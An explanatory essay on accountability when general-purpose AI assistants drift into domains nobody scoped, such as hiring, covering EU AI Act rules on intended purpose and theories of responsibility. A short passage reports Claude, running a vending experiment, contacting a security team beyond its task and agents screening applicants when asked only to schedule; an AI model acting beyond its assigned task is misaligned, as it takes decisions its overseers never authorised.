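# Who should answer for a general-purpose AI model's behaviour in a domain it was never scoped for

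## How a general-purpose model ends up in a domain nobody took charge of

A general-purpose AI model can do many different kinds of task, and others can build it into their own products. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are examples. An organisation that pays for one may use it to draft contracts, compare job applicants and answer health questions, even though nobody said it was meant for those jobs, tested it on them or took charge of the results. Deciding who should answer when it goes wrong in those jobs is partly a question of law and partly one of how organisations run themselves.

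A domain is a field of work with its own standards and risks, such as hiring, medicine or tax. A domain is unscoped for an AI system when nobody has said the system is meant for it, tested the system in it or taken charge of what the system does there. Tax can be an unscoped domain for an assistant at one company but not for the same assistant at another.

### One model, many buyers, many jobs

A handful of suppliers sell the same few models to a huge number of organisations. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had more than 1 million business customers and more than 7 million workplace seats by the end of 2025, according to its report *The state of enterprise AI* (2025). Copilot, Microsoft's assistant for office work, has since reached 30 million paid seats, according to *Microsoft Copilot Hits 30 Million Seats*, a note by the analyst firm Futurum Group. Some customers give the assistant to their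 staff, while others connect their own software to the model to build something narrower, such as a customer-service chatbot. Neither kind of sale obliges the supplier to find out every use the buyer has in mind, and many suppliers market their products for human resources, recruitment, legal research and public sector decisions, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026).

Even within a single organisation, people use a general-purpose model for many kinds of work. In *How Organizations Use AI*, Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026) sorted 8.7 million messages from 973 organisations, each six months after adopting ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's workplace product, into 60 categories of task. Writing, communication and pulling information together were the most common uses, but legal and regulatory work, finance and data analysis were common too. All five researchers work for OpenAI or under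 contract to it. An automated classifier did the sorting, so a message under "legal" might be a draft contract or a question about public holidays. Some organisations also let staff make their own variants. OpenAI reports that the Spanish bank BBVA regularly uses more than 4,000 versions of ChatGPT with custom instructions and knowledge.

Most firms use AI much less widely than this. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a working paper on a nationally representative survey by the US Census Bureau, found that 18% of American firms used AI in some business function in the winter of 2025–26, and that 57% of those used it in three functions or fewer. The two studies measure different populations, as the trade publication TechInformed pointed out, so their percentages aren't directly comparable. An assistant used in every department is probably typical of organisations that buy a large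 licence, but much less typical of business in general. Even so, using AI in only three functions can cause problems if one of them is hiring.

### Who the parties are, and what they owe

Several parties are involved in getting a general-purpose model from training to the people who use it. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, has names for most of them, and the European Commission's *Article 3* page lists the definitions. People use a model as part of an AI system, which combines the model with an interface, instructions, tools and safeguards. A provider develops a model or system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name, whether for money or free. A deployer is an organisation or professional using an AI system under its own authority, so someone who asks a chatbot for recipes at home is not one. The Act's list doesn't define "user", which ordinarily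 means the person who types the request and who may be the deployer's employee or customer.

One firm can hold several of these roles. OpenAI provides both its models and ChatGPT. A bank that builds a chatbot on one of those models and uses it under its own name is both the chatbot's provider and its deployer, while OpenAI remains the model's provider. For this reason, *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) distinguishes between model providers, system providers and deployers. The distinction matters whenever "the provider" is blamed, because in a case like the bank's the term could refer to either company.

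People also use "accountability", "responsibility" and "liability" interchangeably for what these parties owe. Accountability is the duty to explain and justify conduct to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. This is close to the political scientist Mark Bovens's definition, in which an actor answers to a forum that can ask questions and pass judgment. *Follow the Norm* (2026), a paper on the reasons models give for their outputs, also adopts his definition. Responsibility, in the sense that matters most for AI, is the causal link between an actor and an outcome, though the OECD's *Accountability (Principle 1.5)*, part of an intergovernmental set of AI principles, notes that the word often has a moral connotation too. Liability is the legal duty to compensate for harm.

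Whoever causes a harm may not be the one who has to pay for it or explain it. For example, an employee's careless request may cause a harm that her employer has to pay for, while nobody has to explain how it happened.

### Why a task-specific system rarely strays

Before general-purpose models, most of the AI that worried regulators did one job. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers make such a system. They start from the task, such as predicting whether a borrower will repay. They collect records of past loans and their outcomes, train the system to reproduce those outcomes, and then count how often it is right on records they held back from training. The test has an obvious target, the inputs have known limits, and another team with the same data can repeat the exercise. Developer and customer often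 do all this together, so both can usually see, at least roughly, what harm the system might do.

Developers of a general-purpose model don't build it for one particular task. They train it to fill in words blanked out of vast quantities of text, and it acquires an internal representation of language that is useful for many kinds of work. The same model can later screen tenants or write a children's story. Evaluators can't hold back test records for every use a buyer might choose, so they test broad abilities such as reasoning instead. Wang and colleagues call the link between those abilities and performance on particular real-world tasks "often quite tenuous". This is partly because the wording of a request, or extra training by a customer, can markedly change the model's behaviour after it leaves its developer, even on what looks like the same task.

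A general-purpose model may still do a task well, and may well do it better than the specialised tool. But a high score on a general test is only weak evidence of how the model treats job applicants at a warehouse in Leeds, and there is no stronger evidence if nobody has run a test closer to that task.

Narrow AI systems can also be used outside their intended domain, but for fewer tasks than a general-purpose model. A landlord could use a credit-scoring system to screen tenants, which its developers may never have intended, but it would still only produce scores. It wouldn't draft the lease or advise a tenant on her medication.

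### Four routes into an unscoped domain

The most ordinary route begins when an employee tries a general assistant on something new. *Work at the Frontier*, an OpenAI report (Chin and Richmond, 2026), examined a random sample of more than 800,000 work messages from American ChatGPT users in eight groups of occupations. It matched each message to a US government database of the tasks done in each occupation. Generic work such as writing emails made up 61.5% of the messages. Of the remainder, 43.5% concerned a task that historically belonged to an occupation other than the user's. The figure was 69% among human resources staff and 56% among legal staff. In a separate OpenAI survey of 9,000 workers at almost 100 companies, 75% reported being able to complete tasks they previously could not.

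These figures show how readily people use the assistant outside their own occupations, but they are a poor count of unscoped domains. A recruiter who asks which of forty applicants to interview is doing her own job, so Chin and Richmond's method would classify the request as "within occupation", even though nobody may have tested the assistant for choosing applicants. That case is more worrying than a salesperson asking for help with a spreadsheet formula, which crosses an occupational line but puts nobody at risk. Chin and Richmond do conclude that organisations will need clear processes for review and accountability if the crossover lasts.

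An employer may not know that its workers are using AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that workers sometimes use AI for their tasks at firms that have not formally adopted it. Each firm's respondent answered the survey on the workers' behalf, so the figures presumably omit any use the firm had not noticed.

Customers can also take a model into a new domain. Lowe's, an American home-improvement chain, runs an assistant named Mylow on its website, with a companion version for staff in its stores. Together they answer nearly 1 million questions a month about products, projects and orders, according to OpenAI. Suppose a customer asks such a chatbot a medical question, such as whether the fumes from a paint stripper are safe during pregnancy. The builder's instructions and safeguards keep the chatbot to its intended subjects, but the underlying model can still talk about pregnancy.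 If those safeguards have a gap, the customer gets an answer. Unlike an employee, she has signed no policy on acceptable use and has no manager to ask.

Sometimes the product changes without the buyer doing anything new. The workplace licence that Chatterji and colleagues studied began as ChatGPT and grew to include Codex, an agent that OpenAI first aimed at programmers. An agent is a system that takes actions towards a goal, such as editing files or operating a browser, with limited human supervision. In their data, which end in March 2026, ChatGPT still produced the overwhelming majority of the output. By June, according to OpenAI's *Enterprise signals*, Codex accounted for 64% of the text the two generated for enterprise customers. That figure overstates the shift in work, because an agent produces far more text per job than a chat does. Since February, weekly Codex users had grown 41-fold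 in recruiting and 108-fold in legal departments, compared with fivefold in engineering. OpenAI gives no starting numbers, so there may still be few users in legal departments.

Even so, a buyer who approved a chat assistant in 2024 may now hold a licence for something that can act on the company's files. An administrator may have had to switch the new feature on, but could do so without working out what the recruiting team would do with it.

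An agent can also enter a domain that no person chose. One asked to fill five interview slots from a list of twenty applicants has to pick five people. Its instruction was about a calendar, but following it meant screening candidates. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the general-purpose design of agents makes it difficult to determine their context of use in advance. They describe a 2025 experiment in which the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office vending machine for profit, choosing the stock and setting prices. Claude sold metal cubes at a loss and offered to deliver products in person, in a blue blazer and red tie. When told that it was a computer program, it tried to contact the company's security team, which had nothing to do with running the shop. A later version did much better in Anthropic's offices, but then lost more than $1,000 at the *Wall Street Journal*'s.

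Mistakes like the blazer one should become rarer as models improve, but those like the interview-slot one may not, because a more capable agent can finish more of the job, including the parts that belong to someone else's profession. *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026), a study of what companies fear from agents, reports that practitioners worry about agents "tasking themselves indefinitely" with no clear human owner to stop them.

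### The hiring case

A hypothetical company licenses an assistant for all its staff. One provider built both the assistant and its model. The IT department bought it for emails, documents and meeting notes, and checked the price and security. The HR staff received it along with everyone else.

A recruiter facing a large pile of applications pastes a batch into the assistant and asks which candidates best fit the advertisement. The answer looks sensible and saves her an afternoon. Her colleagues copy the request, and soon the team is using the assistant to make its shortlists. Nobody has tested the assistant for hiring or decided that the company would use it that way. Then the assistant ranks a qualified applicant near the bottom of a batch. The HR staff read only the top few applications, so the company rejects her.

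In the terms above, the recruiters are the users and the company is the deployer. No crash or alert drew attention to the problem. The applicant has no reason to suspect that software played a part in the decision, so she is unlikely to complain, and without a complaint the company has little reason to look. If somebody did look, everyone involved would have a fairly good excuse. The provider sold a general assistant and never saw the applications, the IT department bought a tool for documents, and the recruiters used what their employer gave them. If the company had set out to buy a tool to rank candidates, it would have had to consider the tool's use in hiring from the start, not least because draft guidelines put such tools in the EU's high-risk class, according to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*.

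Real organisations disagree about who is responsible. Some of the professionals interviewed for *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025) were certain that the provider is, while others thought the line too blurred to say. A common remedy is to write down who is responsible for what. *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of AI governance, recommends a matrix of who owns each part of the work, from model design and validation to deployment approval, incident response and redress for users. The invented company could complete most of that matrix and still miss the problem, because the IT department would truthfully sign for deployment approval and no row would cover hiring.

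Three proposals aim to make someone responsible for the model in such a domain. The first is a model owner, a named person in the organisation who answers for the model throughout its life, whichever department uses it. The second is an AI steward for each domain, a person or team who knows a field such as hiring and oversees how AI behaves in it. The third is legal liability for the deployer, which would make the company pay for the harm to the applicant. Rival liability proposals would make the provider pay or split the cost between the two.

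## What counts as a model's scope

The company in the hiring case could argue at length over whether ranking applicants was within the assistant's scope, because "scope" has at least five meanings. It can mean what the model can do, what somebody has tested it for, what its provider says it is for, what the provider's usage policy allows, or what the deployer has approved. A usage policy is the provider's set of contractual rules on what customers may use its model or system for. For the invented company, the five might come out like this:

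| Meaning of "scope" | Who settles it | The hiring case |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | Nobody in particular; it depends on training, instructions and tools | It can rank applicants, and the ranking looks sensible |
| What somebody has tested it for | Whoever runs the tests, usually the provider | General reasoning, but not choosing applicants for these jobs |
| What the provider says it is for | The provider, in its instructions, advertising and technical documents | Office work of all kinds |
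| What the usage policy allows | The provider, by contract | Hiring, if a person reviews the decision |
| What the deployer has approved | The employer | Emails, documents and meeting notes |

A model's capabilities are the broadest measure of its scope and the least useful for deciding who should answer for its behaviour. The assistant's ability to rank applicants shows only that a recruiter who asks for a ranking will get one. Test results are better evidence, but only for the task the tester chose.

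A deployer can also approve a product without approving any particular use of it. The IT department did this, and the recruiters reasonably took the licence on their screens as permission.

A model can usually do the work in a domain it was never scoped for, and the usage policy may well allow it. An employee can therefore truthfully say that the assistant does the job well and that no rule forbids using it, even though nobody answers for the results.

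### What providers allow and advise against

Usage policies tend to allow sensitive uses if a person stays involved, and seldom rule out a whole field of work. OpenAI's policies, as revised in October 2025, barred customers from offering tailored legal or medical advice of the kind that requires a licence unless a licensed professional was suitably involved, and from automating high-stakes decisions in areas such as employment without human review. Google's December 2024 prohibited-use policy for generative AI had a similar rule against unsupervised automated decisions that harm people's rights in areas such as employment, healthcare and law. Google's terms for developers building on Gemini were stricter about medicine, and ruled out use for clinical practice or medical advice.

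Anthropic's September 2025 policy was more explicit about hiring, listing CV screening as a high-risk use alongside legal and healthcare uses. It required a qualified professional to review the output and the customer to disclose that it was using AI. However, these requirements applied only to consumer-facing uses, not to dealings between businesses. It is unclear whether they would have covered the recruiters, because a job applicant is not obviously a consumer and the ranking never left the recruiters' department.

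It is also unclear how much review is enough. The company's HR staff chose whom to interview, so in one sense a person made every decision. But they read only the top few applications, so nobody reviewed the rejection of the applicant near the bottom.

Providers also publish model cards or system cards, which report test results and sometimes warn against particular uses. In its March 2024 card for the Claude 3 models, Anthropic advised against relying on them alone in high-stakes situations. Anthropic said they could support a lawyer or doctor, but customers shouldn't deploy them in place of one. OpenAI's card for gpt-oss, a pair of models it released for download in August 2025, included a disclaimer that they were not for diagnosing or treating disease. The same card reported their scores on HealthBench, OpenAI's own test of conversations about health.

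OpenAI had good reason to publish both the scores and the disclaimer. People will ask health questions regardless of a disclaimer, so it is useful to know how good the answers are. But a buyer who saw only the scores might conclude that medicine was in scope, while one who saw only the disclaimer would conclude that it was not.

### Excluded, or never mentioned

A provider that excludes hiring from its model's scope has at least considered that use. Its customers know the use isn't allowed, and a recruiter who ranks applicants with the model anyway is breaking an enforceable rule. The exclusion doesn't guarantee that the model will refuse her request. If the provider never mentions hiring, customers have much less guidance. The provider may have thought the use harmless, never considered it, or not wanted to discourage sales.

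Employers also have to decide whether staff may use a model in ways their policy doesn't mention. Staff who are given a list of banned uses will probably treat everything else as allowed, while staff who are given a list of approved uses are more likely to ask before trying something new. The choice matters a great deal for a general-purpose model, because it can do more things than any list of bans will cover. But a short list of approved uses can prevent a lot of harmless and useful work, and staff who find it too restrictive may stop asking.

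A company could reasonably combine the two by allowing unrestricted use for low-stakes work and requiring approval for anything that affects a person's job, health or legal position. But then someone has to notice when a low-stakes task becomes high-stakes. The recruiters, for example, began by summarising applications, or something close to it.

### Intended purpose in the AI Act

Article 3(12) of the EU AI Act defines a system's intended purpose as the use its provider intends, including the specific context and conditions of that use. The evidence for it is the provider's instructions, promotional or sales materials, statements and technical documentation. Article 3(13) defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as a use that departs from the intended purpose but may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. Such misuse needn't be malicious. A recruiter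 who ranks applicants with a tool sold only for booking interviews would be misusing it, and its provider could probably have foreseen that.

The distinction matters because a system's intended purpose helps determine whether it is high-risk and therefore subject to strict duties under the Act. A system can be high-risk either because of the product it belongs to, such as a machine with an AI safety component, or because its use is listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including employment, education and law enforcement. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, set out how the Commission would apply these rules, including to systems with no single purpose.

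In paragraph 10 of the draft, the European Commission repeats the Act's definition of intended purpose and notes that foreseeable misuse falls outside it. In paragraph 11, it asks providers to describe unambiguously the uses they envisage, even if there are many.

Paragraph 12 matters most for general-purpose systems. If a provider presents a system as broadly applicable, without consistently limiting it or ruling out high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as part of the system's intended purpose, particularly where the system can feasibly perform them and the provider could reasonably foresee them. Excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service isn't enough if the provider's examples or advertising promote them. Under paragraph 13, providers make the assessment themselves, and the market surveillance authorities supervise them.

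The Act's definition doesn't mention usage policies, but paragraph 12 counts them among the evidence of what a provider intends. A policy that allows hiring with human review could therefore be evidence that the provider intends a high-risk use, because it sets a condition for that use instead of excluding it. The human review doesn't take the system out of the high-risk class either, since the European Commission explains elsewhere in the draft that human involvement can't change the provider's intended purpose. The Commission also expects providers to make the assessment before they put a system on the market, whether or not anyone later uses it for hiring. On this reading, an assistant advertised for all kinds of office work, under a policy like OpenAI's, would probably be high-risk as soon as it went on sale.

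These guidelines are still a draft. The Commission's page lists only the May version, and the consultation on it closed on 23 July. According to Secure Privacy (2026), a company that sells compliance software, the Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of the year. Even then the guidelines won't be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. The duties for Annex III systems don't apply until 2 December 2027, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

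Lawyers are already advising clients on the draft, but their descriptions of paragraph 12 differ. Freshfields writes in *EU AI Act Unpacked #32* (2026) that the purpose of a broadly presented system "may potentially" include high-risk uses, where the Commission wrote "will". DLA Piper reads the paragraph as creating a presumption that such systems are high-risk, and warns that rebutting it may be hard. DLA Piper's reading is closer to the text.

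### A domain is larger than a use

The European Commission's hiring examples show why "is hiring in scope?" is often too broad a question. Ranking applicants, as the recruiters did, is clearly high-risk. The Commission classes a tool that lists the "top 5 candidates" as high-risk even though recruiters can override it. But a tool that only arranges interview times is exempt, and so is one that organises CVs in a searchable database. A tool that writes job descriptions is exempt if a recruiter has supplied the tasks and qualifications, but high-risk if it works out the qualifications itself.

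A single general-purpose assistant or agent can do all of these. The agent asked to fill five interview slots would resemble the exempt scheduling tool if it only compared calendars, but choosing whom to interview is the ranking tool's work. Its legal class would still depend on what its provider intended, so two agents could do the same thing and only one be high-risk. Under the draft, a provider couldn't avoid the rules by dividing the job between several small systems, because the Commission would assess them as one system if their linked actions together served a high-risk purpose.

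Annex III also leaves out many uses a company might worry about. The draft describes its list as exhaustive, and the entry on justice covers systems that assist judicial authorities or are for settling disputes out of court. Drafting an ordinary supply contract at a private company isn't on the list. Contract drafting can still be an unscoped domain at that company, and a badly drafted contract can be expensive, but the high-risk rules would not settle who answers for it.

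### Is everything in scope, or nothing?

If a provider advertises one assistant for every kind of office work, one could reasonably argue that nothing is outside the assistant's scope, because a company shouldn't be able to sell a product for everything without answering for particular uses. Paragraph 12 of the draft partly supports this view, but the draft doesn't treat ability alone as enough. In a footnote, the European Commission says that a system for evaluating contract bids isn't high-risk merely because it could in theory evaluate a bid from a self-employed person, so long as it judges the proposal and doesn't in effect select or exclude the person.

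If every use were in scope, there would also be no foreseeable misuse, because no use could fall outside the intended purpose. In its consultation response, *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the German Chamber of Commerce and Industry (DIHK) complains that paragraph 12 already makes misuse hard to distinguish from intended purpose. The complaint has merit, because the Act makes foreseeability part of the definition of misuse, while the draft uses it as evidence of purpose. For example, a provider could easily foresee that recruiters will paste applications into an office assistant, and that fact seems to count towards both misuse and intended purpose.

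The limits a provider sets can distinguish a model's purpose from its misuse. Ranking job applicants would be within the purpose of an assistant advertised for any task, but it would be a misuse of one whose provider had excluded hiring in everything it published. Providers still have to guess how much they must exclude, and how often. The chamber asks for sample wording and a checklist, which seems reasonable because a wrong guess could be expensive for a small firm.

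The software industry would prefer to define a system's scope by the customer's choice of use. BSA, a trade association for business software companies, argues in its *Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI* (2026) that the draft would "effectively eliminate" the category of general-purpose systems. In its view, any customer who puts such a system to a high-risk use changes the system's purpose and must answer for the result. Article 25 of the Act does pass the provider's duties to a deployer who changes a system's purpose in this way. DLA Piper similarly describes the user as the one who defines the intended purpose of a multi-purpose system. This position implies that nothing is in a general-purpose system's scope until a deployer chooses a use.

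This view also has some merit. BSA points out that providers may not be able to see or control what their customers do. Nobody can test a system on a company's own vacancies before the company has decided to use it for them. DIHK adds that uses may evolve and that providers can't define them all in advance.

However, this view is hard to reconcile with the Act, which defines intended purpose by what the provider intends. The provider also has to make its assessment before the sale, so a purpose set only by the customer's choice would come too late. And some providers have already chosen a purpose themselves by advertising their products for recruitment. BSA represents companies that would have to take on the extra duties, so its reading is also the one that would burden its members least.

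Another difficulty is that nobody at the company in the hiring case decided to use the assistant for hiring, and the practice just spread among the recruiters. If scope depended on a deployer's decision, ranking applicants would never have been in scope, even while the assistant was doing it every week. A rule that holds whoever chooses a use responsible needs a way to handle uses that nobody chose. CDT Europe, a digital rights organisation, has asked the Commission to specify when a deployer takes on the provider's responsibilities, according to CADE's *CDT Europe calls for revisions to the European Commission's draft guidance*.

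A provider and its customer can each set a model's scope, but both claims treat scope as one boundary that one party draws. A provider that advertises an assistant for recruitment has declared recruitment to be within its scope, whatever its customers later decide. An employer that lets its staff rank applicants with the assistant has chosen a more specific use, with its own vacancies, applicants and instructions, which the provider had no opportunity to test. The provider and the employer can therefore both be at fault.

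### Why it isn't like prescribing a drug off-label

Medicine has an established way of handling unapproved uses. A regulator approves a drug for particular conditions, which the label lists. Doctors in many countries may still prescribe it for other uses, a practice called off-label prescribing. In the United States and the EU, the manufacturer generally may not promote the drug for those uses. Ranking applicants with an office assistant looks similar at first. The product is legally on sale, nobody has approved this use of it, and the person using it thinks it worth trying. The limit on promotion, like paragraph 12, also makes it harder for a company to profit from a use while disowning it.

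But regulators approve a drug for a particular condition, based on trials in patients who have it. A doctor who prescribes the drug for another condition therefore knows what the approved use is, and she may be able to apply some of what the trials showed about dose and side effects. An office assistant has usually been through no comparable trials or approval for any of its jobs. No regulator had approved the assistant for meeting notes either, so the recruiters weren't departing from an approved use.

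A drug also has a licensed prescriber, who has trained for years, has examined the patient and can lose her licence if she can't justify the treatment. A recruiter needs no licence to rank applicants with software, and may not realise that she is doing anything unusual. The comparison works better for a doctor who asks a general assistant a clinical question, because she can judge the answer and her profession can discipline her. But she has no label to consult, and the provider may have updated the model since she last used it.

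## What makes someone the right party to answer

When the company rejects a good applicant because of an assistant's ranking, she could demand an explanation from the recruiter, the recruiter's manager, the company or the provider. Each played some part and could blame one of the others. Choosing between them requires knowing what it means to answer for something, and what makes it fair to expect that of a particular person or firm.

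### Accountability needs somebody to answer to

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Bovens defines accountability as a relation between an actor and the forum it answers to, such as a court, an auditor, a professional body or a boss. Bovens was writing about European public bodies, but the definition works just as well for companies.

Under this definition, publishing information isn't enough. A system card, for example, doesn't give any particular forum the ability to question the provider about its model. The actor must also face some possibility of consequences, or it is only volunteering information. The forum itself doesn't need the power to punish. An ombudsman, for example, can expose bad management and leave parliament to act on it.

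An actor may also answer to several forums that apply different standards, which Bovens calls the problem of many eyes. The hiring case could involve at least four such relations:

| Who answers | To whom | For what | By what standard | With what possible consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The recruiter | Her manager | How she made the shortlist | The company's rules for staff | A warning |
| The HR manager | Senior management | How the team chooses applicants | The company's hiring policy | A poor appraisal, or losing the job |
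| The company | A court or regulator | Rejecting the applicant | Employment and discrimination law | Compensation or a fine |
| The provider | The company, as its customer | What it said about the assistant | The contract | A claim, or a lost customer |

In the case described, none of this happens, because the applicant doesn't know about the software and nobody else has asked. Accountability also comes after the event, when it may be too late to help the applicant. But Bovens points out that people anticipate judgement and adjust their conduct. A manager who expects questions about next month's shortlist has a reason to find out today how the team makes it.

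### Too many people had a hand in it

Bovens also discusses the "problem of many hands", a phrase from a 1980 article by the political scientist Dennis Thompson. Outsiders often can't tell who contributed what to an organisation's conduct. Decisions involve many people, newcomers adopt practices they didn't design, and people leave before the results of their ideas appear. Bovens calls the result an interplay of "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions". The company's shortlisting method is a small example. One recruiter tried it, her colleagues copied her, and she may have changed jobs before anything went wrong.

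According to Bovens, a forum can respond in four ways. It can treat the organisation as a single actor, as courts often do, which avoids working out who did what. It can start with the person at the top, as parliaments do with ministers. It can hold any member responsible for the whole, which is quick but could mean punishing a payroll clerk for a shortlist the clerk had no part in. Or it can judge each person by their own contribution. Bovens thinks this last approach is the most morally adequate, but it requires the forum to separate the contributions of many people. A sensible compromise is for the applicant to deal with the company, and for the company to establish internally who did what.

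Software makes the problem worse. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) revisits four barriers to accountability in computing that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum identified in 1996. Large systems have many builders, so a failure may originate far from where anyone made a decision. Developers dismiss errors as inevitable "bugs". People blame the computer, which can't be held responsible. Software companies own their products but disclaim liability for them.

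Cooper and colleagues argue that all four barriers have grown with machine learning. Firms now build on models that other firms trained for many purposes, and each of those models is the work of many hands. They argue that a creator who didn't properly specify a model's intended use may deserve at least some of the blame for harm in a specific use. They also show how statistical error can become an excuse. If developers expect a skin-cancer detector to be right 94% of the time, they can describe any single misdiagnosis as expected, and blame a "bug" if the overall rate turns out worse. The recruiters' assistant has no expected error rate for ranking applicants, so nobody could say whether it was performing badly.

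### The responsibility gap

When many people contribute to an outcome, it is hard to find the person responsible. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argues that for some machines there is no such person. He starts from the view that we can justly hold someone responsible only if she knows the relevant facts and can freely choose what to do. For an ordinary machine, we can tell who that is from the operating manual, in which the manufacturer specifies what the machine will do and so hands control of it to the operator. A man who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because people don't expect candles to explode.

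Matthias thought that machines that learn while in use upset this arrangement. In one of his examples, a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office building leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The operator never told the lift to do that, and the manufacturer couldn't have predicted it, because the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. Matthias concludes that nobody has enough control over such a machine to be responsible for what it does. He calls this the responsibility gap, and thinks society will have to deal with it because people won't give these machines up.

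An office assistant is more like the candle than the lift. Its model usually doesn't retrain itself on the company's work, and when its behaviour changes, the provider has often updated it. Nobody told the company what the assistant would do with job applications, so by Matthias's reasoning the provider never properly handed over control of that use. In a footnote, he allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling adaptive lifts without properly advertising their dangers. He sets this aside as a different point, but in an unscoped domain it is close to the main one. By 2023 he was arguing that closing the gap meant tackling companies such as Google and Apple, according to The Irish Times' *Things happen every day for which no one is held responsible* (2023).

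### Blaming the nearest person

In practice, people usually find someone to blame. Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that it is often the person closest to the machine. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A person acting as a moral crumple zone protects the technology by absorbing the blame when an automated system fails, even though she had limited control over it.

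One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct reading of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which was full. Thinking there was too much water, they shut off the emergency pumps. Managers had long ignored trouble with the filters, one of which had clogged and started the sequence. But within two weeks the *Los Angeles Times* ran a headline blaming the accident mainly on human error. A presidential commission later described systemic problems at the plant, but still wrote that without "human failures" the accident would have been a minor incident.

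Elish accepts that the operators made mistakes, but objects that the blame didn't extend to the people who designed the control room or ran the plant. The recruiter is in a similar position. She decided to paste the applications into an assistant she hadn't chosen, and nobody had told her how well it ranks people or whether she could use it for that. A usage policy that allows hiring with human review makes her even easier to blame, because the provider can say that the human reviewer failed. Disciplining her might be justified, but it wouldn't stop another recruiter with the same assistant and a pile of applications from doing the same thing.

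Matthias worries that nobody will be blamed, and Elish worries that the wrong person will be. Both can happen in the same case if the provider and the company's management each successfully argue that they lacked control, which leaves only the recruiter to blame.

### The argument that nobody is accountable

These ideas can be combined into an argument that excuses both the provider and the deployer:

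- It is fair to hold someone to account for a model's behaviour only if they could control and foresee it.
- The provider controls the model but doesn't know the use, while the deployer knows the use but doesn't control the model.
- So it isn't fair to hold either of them to account.

The division of knowledge and control is partly real. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) write that developers know their models' limitations but not how people will use them, while users know what they will use a model for but may not know where it fails. The paper, which Microsoft helped to fund, concludes that placing the whole burden on any one party would be unfair, but this does not justify excusing everyone. Reed and colleagues would keep the organisation using the AI primarily responsible and have the others share responsibility according to their contribution,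 knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm.

But providers know more about how their models are used than the argument implies. OpenAI has sorted millions of customers' messages by type of work, so it can learn that recruiters use its products, and roughly what for, without seeing any particular shortlist. The hiring company also has more control than it might admit. It may have little power to change the model, but it decides who gets the assistant and whether anyone reads the lowest-ranked applications.

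The deployer also often doesn't know how the model is being used in an unscoped domain. The recruiters knew what they were doing, but perhaps nobody above them did. If so, the company lacked knowledge as well as full control, which seems to help the argument, but it lacked knowledge because it never asked.

Ignorance is a good excuse only for someone who couldn't reasonably have avoided it. The IT department could have asked the HR staff what they would do with their licences. Reed and colleagues give three reasons why an organisation may not know about a risk in the AI it uses: the supplier kept the risk confidential, the supplier didn't know about it either, or the risk came from an interaction between several firms' components and appeared only in use. A supplier that conceals a known flaw is culpable. If nobody could have found the flaw before the system was in use, everyone has a decent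 excuse, at least until the first complaint.

People also shouldn't have to foresee a model's specific behaviour to be answerable for it. The provider chose to release an assistant for all kinds of office work without settling whether that included hiring, and the company chose to give it to its recruiters without settling that either, though nobody chose to put this applicant near the bottom of the batch. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) compares a language model to a die with an astronomical number of sides. The maker chooses how to make the die, though not how any throw lands, and should consider how often it will land badly. It is fair to ask the maker to justify that choice even if nobody could have predicted the throw.

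People can also agree in advance to answer for things they don't directly control. A minister answers to parliament for the work of officials she has never met. Cooper and colleagues note that accountable actors may include people who didn't directly cause a harm but have the right position, the money or the ability to explain it. This seems fair if the person accepts the role knowingly and has the power to ask questions and stop things. If they have the title without the power, the organisation has only appointed someone to take the blame for failures they can't prevent.

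Finally, people can have to pay for a harm without being at fault. Courts have long applied this rule, called strict liability, to dangerous activities such as blasting with explosives. In *Just Strict Liability*, Tilley (2022) offers a moral reason to extend it to AI. She argues that someone who gives a machine a task that calls for human care gives up the ability to provide that care, which is a wrong even if the machine is efficient and low-risk. This is easier to accept for a doctor and patient than for a recruiter and a stranger's CV, although the applicant probably did expect a person to read hers. There are also economic arguments that don't need this premise. Matthias mostly treats moral responsibility and legal liability together, so he moves too quickly from nobody being to blame to nobody being liable. Even he accepts that when nobody is at fault, society still bears the cost,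 for example through taxes and insurance.

A smaller gap remains despite these objections. Suppose the company had tested the assistant on its own vacancies and checked its rankings regularly, and the provider then released a carefully tested update that unexpectedly made the rankings worse. Perhaps nobody would deserve blame for the first few applicants affected. In the hiring case, however, nobody tested anything.

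### Dividing responsibility into layers

If several parties each have some of the knowledge and control, they could share the responsibility. Hilbert, a communication scholar at the University of California, Davis, proposes dividing it across five layers: the objective that developers set for a model, its training, its deployment, the user's request and the oversight that follows. He argues that identifiable people make deliberate choices at every layer. Their responsibility depends on how specific their intention was and whether they knew, or should have known, that this kind of harm could result. A court would ask whose conduct was involved, whether it caused a foreseeable harm and how large a share each party bears. A clear warning from the developer could shift some of its share to the user.

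This works fairly well for the provider, which trained and sold the assistant, and for the recruiter, who typed the request. It is less convincing for the company. Hilbert describes deployers as choosing a setting, an audience and safeguards (or no safeguards), but the company made no decision about hiring at all. He could still hold it responsible for what it should have known, but that would be because it was careless, and tracing intentions would add very little. He also acknowledges that existing law makes it hard to prove each party's share when several firms have contributed to one system.

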